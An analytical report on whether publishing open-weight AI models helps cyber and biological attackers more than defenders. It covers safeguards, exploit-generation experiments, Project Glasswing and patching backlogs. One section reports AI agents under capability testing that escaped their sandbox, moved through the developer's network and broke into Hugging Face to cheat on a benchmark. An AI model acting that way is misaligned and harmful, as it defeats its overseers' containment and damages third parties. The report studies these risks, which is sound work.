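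A refusal rate alone can also make a safeguard look better than it is, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Across a broader set of requests, Beam refused 88.9% of harmful ones but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. Safeguards on closed models also catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change after which Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Many of the questions passed on before the change came from people asking about things like their own lab results.

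A refusal rate also does not show how much less an attacker achieves. An attacker who is refused nine times may get all the help they need from the tenth answer. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures how different safeguard settings change a biology assistant's answers and warns that claims about human capability need other evidence.

### Building safeguards into the weights

If developers could make safeguards that survived publication, the difference between open and closed models would shrink. Casper and colleagues review two approaches.

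The first is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In several experiments this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of further training on the missing material, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right material to train on could be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

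Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information about a subject that was removed from its training data. When researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer, it answered questions about biological threats well. Many models can now search the web, so they may be able to find what was filtered out. It is an open question whether a filtered model would use such sources as skilfully as a model trained on the subject, although human experts search better than novices do.

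The second approach is to train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge or to resist later changes. Developers of these methods often report that the defences withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Other researchers attacking the same kinds of defence have usually broken them sooner, and the best defences have lasted several hundred training steps. The methods that hold out longest tend to make the model worse at everything else.

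Both approaches are more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of virology and still sell it as a good programming assistant. But exploiting a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as fixing it, so a model without that knowledge would also be less useful to defenders.

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained the model for harm to test how dangerous it could become once published. This is still the best-known attempt at such a measurement. OpenAI had also filtered the training data, but according to Casper and colleagues the filtering was ineffective. The result was reassuring mostly because the model's ability was limited, and open-weight models in general have since become more capable. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published eight months later, scores well above gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index.

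Few developers have copied the method. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Reflection AI reused part of OpenAI's reasoning when it rated Beam's biological risk as limited because Beam added little to the open-weight models already available. That argument is reasonable for this release, since Kimi K3 outscored Beam in the small trial, but it sets no limit on how capable the next Kimi may be.

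### A trial with three groups

The missing experiment is a single trial that compares all three columns of the opening table. Researchers would randomly assign people to use a search engine, a closed model with its safeguards on, or an open-weight model with its refusals removed. People in the closed-model group should be free to switch between closed models, as a real attacker would. To find out who benefits most, the researchers could run it once with novices and once with people who have some training.

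The trial would have to be larger than Active Site's. If 5% of people succeed with the closed model, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% with the open one would need about 140 people in each of three groups, or 420 in all. Detecting a rise to 25% would take only about 50 per group. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 420 people would cost about $5.2 million, but the actual total would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since a team of four spent more than a year on the first trial. A hacking trial would be simpler because it needs no laboratory.

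The organisers of a trial should not stand to gain from a particular result. All the planning trials described above and the comparison of refusal rates across 13 open-weight models come from companies that sell models. Active Site is independent, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of its funding and had a seat on the trial's advisory board, though no authority over the design. Government institutes such as AISI could run a trial themselves or oversee one that several companies pay for jointly.

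Timing is harder to solve. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This works for closed models because a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but METR acknowledges that it fails for releases that nobody can reverse. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, while the laboratory work alone in the Active Site trial took eight. Researchers could instead test a new closed model with and without its safeguards as soon as it sets a record. The version without safeguards would stand in for the open-weight models likely to reach the same level some months later, and the results might be ready before those models are released.

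If people with the unprotected version did at least ten points better than people with the protected one in a trial of the size above, that would be strong evidence that publishing weights of that quality adds to attackers' means. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lay below ten points, that would be equally strong evidence that publishing them adds less than ten points, at least for the task and the people tested.

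## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model

Defenders can use the same open-weight model as attackers, so more capable attackers do not necessarily cause more damage. Researchers have produced a fair amount of theory about which side gains more and some good experiments on attackers, but very little data on the damage itself.

### When both sides improve at once

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws. In their simplest model, a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, and defenders find and fix D of them at random. On average, the number of flaws left for attackers to use is:

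> Usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, attackers have 9 that defenders missed. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. If each side finds 90, attackers have 9 again, and if each side finds all 100, attackers have none. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. A better model that everyone can use has the same effect as extra effort, so it could favour either side, depending on how many flaws people can already find.

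Saxe's point that defenders outnumber attackers fits into this formula. If defenders always find twice as many flaws as attackers, the number of usable flaws peaks at 12.5 instead of 25. The peak comes sooner, when attackers can find a quarter of the flaws rather than half.

The model assumes that the two searches are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern held under several more realistic assumptions, but in the long run defenders win only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that companies must invest in defence, because if D stays at zero, every improvement in the tools helps attackers.

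### Why software may differ from biology

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

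By these tests, software flaws are easier to fix than flaws in physical locks. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Some viruses are even harder to defend against because there may be no remedy to distribute. Decades of work have not produced a vaccine against HIV, for example. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biosecurity already favours attackers and that AI may add to their advantage.

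Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to apply conclusions from computer security to their own field, because much misuse of AI exploits people's habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and they have good reason to keep doing so. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

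They wrote this when the dispute was about GPT-2. Their framework still applies, but defenders can use a model that finds flaws to look for thousands of them, whereas a report describes only one. A general-purpose model may also help with scams or biological viruses, so an advantage for defenders in software is not enough to decide whether to publish it.

### Advantages on each side

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Lohn considered how AI might change each one and found no single answer. The table lists eight of these arguments, with a possible measurement for each. Saxe relies on the first two.

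| Argument | Side it favours | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders control the software and can check it before release | Defenders | Share of serious flaws that developers fix before release |
| Defenders are more numerous and have more computing power | Defenders | Computing time that each side spends searching the same software |
| Attackers must get through every layer of defence | Defenders | Share of working exploits that lead to a full break-in |
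| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defenders | Time between a break-in and its discovery |
| Attackers need to succeed only once | Attackers | Chance that at least one attempt a year succeeds against a given organisation |
| Attackers choose their targets | Attackers | Share of losses that fall on the organisations with the least protection |
| Defenders' fixes must not break working systems | Attackers | Time that defenders spend testing a fix before they install it |
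| Many systems rely on the same components | Attackers | Number of victims per exploited flaw |

The argument that attackers need only one success matters more as attempts get cheaper, because attackers can make more of them. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. To keep the risk at 63% over 200 attempts, defenders would have to halve the chance that each attempt succeeds.

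*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) adds that attackers can tolerate a model's mistakes more easily than defenders can. An attacker whose exploit fails can try another, while a hospital that lets an unreliable model change its systems may cause an outage.

Defenders' advantage in computing power is also limited. Lohn notes that defenders can run a large model on their own network, while an attacker who has broken in can't do so without risking detection. But anyone can search open-source software for flaws on their own machines, where no defender is watching. Published weights are most useful to attackers for this kind of search.

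Zhang cites early polling that suggests experts increasingly agree that attackers may gain more, at least in the short term. Saxe thinks defenders could gain more, but says the result depends on who adopts the new abilities, how, and how fast. The two views are compatible if attackers adopt the abilities sooner.

### Two experiments on the patch gap

Finding a flaw usually helps defenders only if they fix it, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. This gap is convenient to study in Firefox because its maker, Mozilla, develops the browser in public. A fix can appear in the source code days or weeks before the release that delivers it to users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla presents such fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves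 out the details of the flaw.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could see through this. With their colleagues at Epoch AI, they gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked alone for up to 48 hours.

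GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each time, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, possibly including saved passwords. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

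The $1,000 leaves out setup costs. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, or about $17,000 per version. Some of that paid for a realistic offline environment and preliminary tests, some of which a criminal might not need. A criminal's first attack would therefore probably cost more than $1,000, though later ones might not.

The six successes are also not fully independent. According to Ament and colleagues, the attacks all combined the same unpublished flaw with one that Mozilla had fixed in its code but not yet in a released version of Firefox. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which alone might have stopped all six attacks. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, which failed, but they caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

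Anthropic had studied the same problem in June, using its own models with their safeguards switched off. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested the models on 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs a web page's code. They gave each model the code change, the component's name and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the report describing the flaw. They counted a crash as a success only if it happened in the unfixed version and not in the fixed one. They also required a working exploit to read a secret that should have been out of its reach.

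| Model | Fixes turned into a crash, out of 18 | Fixes turned into a working exploit, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |

Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first exploit and about 12 hours to produce all eight. The median time from a fix appearing in the code to its release was 19 days. Because there were only 18 fixes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%. Even the low end would give an attacker several exploits a month from a browser with this many fixes.

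The main limit of the Firefox test is that it used only the browser's engine, so the exploits did not have to get past the browser's other defences. Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code attackers can't read. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Mythos Preview took full control of the machine with eight of them, at an average cost of about $2,000. Keeping source code secret therefore gives less protection than it used to.

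Attackers used to need much longer. In 2017, the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. These figures come from real attacks and the newer ones from laboratory work, so they are not strictly comparable, but the drop from weeks to hours is too large for that difference to explain fully.

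Neither experiment measures what defenders can do with the same models, and Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. Their results are strong evidence that software makers can no longer safely publish a fix weeks before delivering it to users. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and both Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If software makers could shorten the gap between publishing and delivering a fix to a few hours, published fixes would be much less useful to attackers, though organisations that install updates slowly would still be exposed.

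### From an exploit to harm

Building an exploit is one step in an attack. The attacker also has to choose a target, get the exploit to it, avoid detection, and turn the access into money or damage. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of building a working exploit and a 50% chance of completing each of the last three steps. The whole attack succeeds 2.5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a model raises the chance of building an exploit to 80%, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. Even if the model always produced a working exploit, the attack would succeed only 12.5% of the time, because the other steps would still fail as often as before.

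Xiao and colleagues think building exploits was the step that depended most on scarce experts. If so, making exploits easier to build could also lead to more attempts, an effect this calculation leaves out.

Modern browsers deliberately add steps to an attack by running each web page in a sandbox, an isolated process with little access to the rest of the computer. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox would have limited the effect of the exploits Opus 4.6 built for Firefox early in 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that several of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ways out of the sandbox, which are useful only to someone who has already taken over the process inside it. In October, however, GLM-5.3 found and combined the necessary steps by itself, and layers of defence protect people less when one model can find a way through each of them.

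The order in which models learn to find and exploit flaws also affects the balance. Defenders need to find flaws and fix them, while attackers need to find and exploit them, so a model that can find flaws but not exploit them mainly helps defenders. Opus 4.6 was close to that description in March. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic thought at the time that the gap between the two skills was unlikely to last very long, and the company announced Mythos Preview in April.

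### Whether flaws run out

If software has a limited number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find, but if the supply is practically endless, attackers will find others even after defenders fix thousands. The value of a head start depends on the rediscovery rate, which is how often one searcher finds a flaw that another has already found.

Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders get early access to a new model and fix 600 of them. Attackers then get a model that finds 300.

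| How the searches overlap | Attackers' 300 flaws that defenders have already fixed | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mostly find different flaws | 30 (10%) | 270 |
| Both sides find flaws at random | 180 (60%) | 120 |
| Attackers find only flaws that defenders found too | 300 (100%) | 0 |

With the same head start and the same 600 repairs, defenders remove between a tenth and all of the flaws the attackers find, depending on the row. The middle row uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. The results in every row hold only if users have installed the fixes.

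Before models could find flaws, the evidence suggested that attackers and defenders mostly found different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe described the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders have found, so finding flaws does little to disarm attackers. A 2017 RAND study, which Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the most sophisticated analysis at the time, supported his argument but did not settle the matter. They also suggested that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favour defenders.

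There are signs that people using AI models independently find the same flaws. LINUX.ORG.RU's *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that in Epoch AI's experiment, the model discovered the same unpublished Firefox flaw anew in each attack. A defender who had run GLM-5.3 on Firefox with similar instructions might well have found it too. But these were runs of one model on nearly identical software, so they are weak evidence of how often two different models would find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* cites the security researcher Himanshu Anand, who says that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume that nobody else has. He therefore favors abandoning the custom of giving software makers up to 90 days to prepare a fix. If rediscovery is frequent, fixing a flaw does more to protect users, and delaying the fix puts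 them at greater risk.

In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Bobby Holley of Mozilla is optimistic about defenders' prospects. He argues that attackers have depended on flaws that take a person months to find, and that their advantage shrinks if machines make every flaw easy to find, because defenders can then find them too.

So far, there is no clear sign that security bugs are running out. Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Five months later, Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* that a single round of updates to the two browsers had fixed more than 100 more. This is weak evidence that the bugs are not running out, since better models can find flaws that earlier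 ones missed and programmers keep adding code.

To estimate how many flaws remain in a program, researchers could use a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams separately search the same version of the program. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams using the same model would find many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so the teams should use different models and ideally include people.

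Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws in software. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use their own AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the software's maker. Either change would help defenders in the long run but would take time.

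### Which measurements can tell the difference

A useful indicator has to behave differently depending on which side is gaining more. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that a rise in disclosed flaws is 95% likely whichever side gains more. The ratio is 1, and the rise is no evidence for either hypothesis. If a halving of the flaws that attackers exploit is 30% likely when defenders gain more and 5% likely when attackers do, the ratio is 6, and seeing that halving should make people considerably more confident that defenders gain more.

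| Indicator | If attackers gain more | If defenders gain more |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed flaws | Rise | Rise |
| Flaws exploited before a fix exists | Rise | Fall, perhaps after an early rise |
| Time from disclosure to first attack | Falls | May also fall |
| Losses from attacks | Rise | Fall, perhaps after an early rise |

*Counts of disclosed flaws* are the easiest figures to get and the least informative. One would expect both Firefox's record month and the wave of disclosures in October 2026 whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The counts also depend on how flaws are recorded. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, write that Mozilla used to group certain flaws its own staff had found under one catalogue number and now publishes a separate notice for each. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

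*Flaws exploited in practice* are a closer measure of harm. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used this measure to study Project Glasswing, comparing the large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change.

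Mosk concludes that the model helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers used them. The falling share of disclosed flaws that were exploited supports this less than it seems to. If a firm goes from 100 disclosures with three exploited to 300 with three exploited, the share falls by two thirds even though attackers are using as many flaws as before. The unchanged number of exploited flaws is more informative. It counts against the fear that many new fixes would give attackers many new exploits, but it does not show that attacks became rarer. For most of the period since Glasswing began, attackers had no open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview, so the study is about the value of a head start rather than the effect of both sides having the same model.

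Some alarming cases have drawn attention to *time to exploitation*. Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the programming tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another tool, Marimo, after less than ten hours. Such cases show that fast attacks happen, but the average time to exploitation can mislead. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws after one day and another five after 40 days, an average of 20.5 days. If defenders start installing every fix within a month, the five late attacks fail. The average then drops to one day, which looks worse, although the number of successful attacks has halved.

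People care most about *losses*, but these are slow to appear and hard to attribute. Victims often don't disclose them, and one very large attack can outweigh a year of small ones. Each side's costs are no easier to measure. Lohn notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. High spending on defence could mean either that attackers are winning or that defenders have made attacks harder.

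Of the four measures, the number of flaws exploited before a fix exists, together with losses, can best separate the hypotheses if researchers follow both for several years. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve rises before it falls, so a bad first year would not show that attackers will keep their advantage. Counting the new serious flaws that each successive model finds, with the same computing budget, in old code that nobody has changed except to fix it would help locate the peak. A steady decline in that count would suggest that defenders are exhausting the supply of flaws.

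The effect of publishing weights would be hard to isolate even with good figures. Mosk could compare firms with and without access, but when a developer publishes a model, everyone gets it on the same day, which leaves no group without access. Researchers could instead compare software that the model can attack with software that it can't. Epoch AI's results suggest, for example, that GLM-5.3 is a much greater threat to Firefox than to Chrome. If published weights help attackers more, exploitation of the first kind of software should rise relative to the second after August 2026. If it falls instead, because defenders used the model to repair that software first, that would be evidence that the weights help defenders more.

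## Whether defenders adopt the tools in time

A better model protects people only after defenders get access to it, use it to find flaws, and produce fixes, and users install those fixes. Publishing the model's weights directly changes only the first of these four steps, so how much defenders gain from publication depends on how much the other three delay them.

Suppose a software company can repair 10 flaws a week and get 25 fixes a week onto its customers' machines. The smallest number in each row is the number of flaws it closes per week.

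| | Finds | Can repair | Can install | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| With the model | 100 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| With a model twice as good at finding flaws | 200 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| With the first model and four times the repair staff | 100 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

The model makes the company twenty times better at finding flaws but only doubles the number it closes, so the extra findings make the backlog grow faster. The time needed to close a single flaw is the sum of the delays at each step. If confirming it takes 2 days, fixing it 14 and installing the fix 60, a tool that halves the repair time shortens the total from 76 days to 69.

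### Getting access

The first organisations in Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the company later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries.

The three tiers that Anthropic opened to applicants in October differ in what they allow. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Defense Access is for work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access, for a small group, has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic tested its model Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary customers,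 46 for Defense Access and none for Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the company had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Z.ai gave vetted partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else.

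### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known case of safeguards getting in defenders' way began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could build exploits. OpenAI (2026) writes that it had reduced refusals and switched off the filters it uses on its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, only a server that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark, ExploitGym, and broke into its systems to cheat.

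Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the target's side. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The agents collected passwords and keys from that machine and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the agents had altered any public models.

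To learn what the attackers had touched, Hugging Face's staff analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what they say usually takes days. They did not yet know who had attacked them. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

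Many people concluded that defenders need open weights. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag its account. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the policy institute CEPA, argues that capable attackers will get such models regardless of the law, so the question is whether defenders can get them too. He also writes that the open model "succeeded in defusing the danger", which goes further than Hugging Face's account. In that account, GLM-5.2 helped staff understand the attack, and the company does not name the model that helped detect it.

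Others see a case for vetted access. Anthropic's Defense Access tier is for incident response, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own programme after the break-in. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

That advice points to two weaknesses of vetted access. A company has to apply before it needs help, and few will have done so by the time an intruder breaks in. It also has to share its logs with another company. But an organisation without Hugging Face's hardware and staff might find it easier to apply for access than to run a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

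It is still unclear whether the closed model would have analysed the logs through a vetted account. The 46 blocked tasks don't settle this, because Anthropic presents the blocks as evidence of safety, which suggests that the tasks resembled attacks more than investigations. Researchers could test the question cheaply by giving logs from 20 past break-ins to a closed model through an ordinary account, the same model through a Defense Access account, and an open-weight model. They would record how many logs were analysed in each case and how much of each attack was reconstructed correctly. If the closed model did as well through the Defense Access account as the open-weight model did, the incident would support open weights only for organisations that had not applied for access or could not share their data.

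### From findings to fixes

By May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Hacker News reports that by July they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. Anthropic based that figure on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times as large.

It is much harder to tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that firms such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software quietly, so outsiders can measure only the project's work on open-source software. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

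Some signs suggest that large firms can keep up. Anthropic's May update reports that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that companies using another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Mosk found stronger evidence. Firms with early access disclosed many more flaws without slowing their repairs, so they must have been fixing more flaws each week.

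Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have been slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts the flaws its models have found in such projects. Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May, and Garrity (2026) records those from September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
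| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Fixed in a released version | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between May and November, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and released fixes for about 23. The number of reports without a fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to address those reports, even if no more arrived.

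That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports are recent, and 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers released without announcing them. But the recent reports don't fully explain the low number of fixes. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed no more than 39% of that first batch after five months.

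The head start ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and the early-September column shows roughly where open-source projects stood then. Maintainers had fixed 421 flaws, while Anthropic's models had found more than 26,000 possible ones. In October, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic was admitting a shortfall in its own project, but it did so while announcing a new one.

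VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen traced the difference to two sets of records. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, while the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. By the second measure, maintainers released 208 fixes in those two months. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it also has an interest in how people see Anthropic's figures.

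Z.ai has also published a disclosure ledger, which Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) discusses. The number of entries in such a ledger is a poor measure of protection. The same article cites a result from the paper that introduced the CyberGym benchmark, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed 9 new flaws.

### Why repairs take so long

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75, which would leave out the slowest repairs because they had not happened yet. A median over all 530 would be fairer, but nobody could calculate it until maintainers had patched at least half.

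In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain the delay by dividing a repair into steps. Someone has to generate a possible finding, check that it is real, show how much harm it could do, prepare a fix with tests, and review and release it. The first step now takes very little work because of AI, so the speed of repairs depends on the people who do the rest.

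Their example is an earlier project in which Opus 4.6 examined Firefox. Mozilla received 112 reports and accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and his co-authors assume that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 would then cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each real vulnerability. They also assume that running the model cost $227 to $909 per vulnerability. These costs are assumed rather than measured, but they show that checking the reports can easily cost as much as finding the vulnerabilities.

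The accuracy of flaw reports matters a great deal to a volunteer maintainer. Suppose the maintainer has nine hours a week, each report takes one hour to check, and each real flaw takes another four hours to fix. The maintainer can fix one flaw a week if one report in five is real, and almost two if every report is real.

The maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, have had trouble with inaccurate reports. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, and only one turned out to be a vulnerability, which was minor. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports that curl has made public, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to judge nine. Anthropic's dashboard shows that outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid. That figure is compatible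 with curl's experience because the firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer already knew about it or sees no reason to fix it.

Severity ratings also create extra work. Garrity compared the ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same flaws, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would get little help in deciding what to fix first.

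Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. Its maintainers no longer have to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can read about the flaws before a fix exists.

Anthropic has responded with an opt-in service that sends open-source projects vulnerability reports straight from its model. Human reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of Anthropic's first 29,000 findings, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join no longer wait for a reviewer, but their maintainers have to check the reports themselves.

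Cornelißen's small service, by contrast, checks every finding and attaches a proof that the maintainer can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects, compared with 12% of those Anthropic has reported. He is describing his own product, and maintainers can handle 120 reports far more easily than 5,000. Still, the difference fits Pesoli's argument that well-documented findings are worth more than numerous ones.

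### Installing the fixes

Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until a patch is released, and the company notes that a released patch may not be widely installed. Researchers customarily wait about 45 days after a patch is released before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. This delay protects users much less now that a model can work out an exploit from the patch itself in two days or less.

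Installing fixes faster would prevent some attacks but far from all. Pesoli and his co-authors cite a VulnCheck report on 884 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in 2025. Attackers exploited about 29% of these on or before the day they were listed in a public catalogue, when few users could have installed a fix. For the other 71%, faster updates might have helped. They also cite two surveys of break-ins, in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% and 33% of cases. Many of the rest began with stolen passwords or deceptive emails, which patches would not have stopped.

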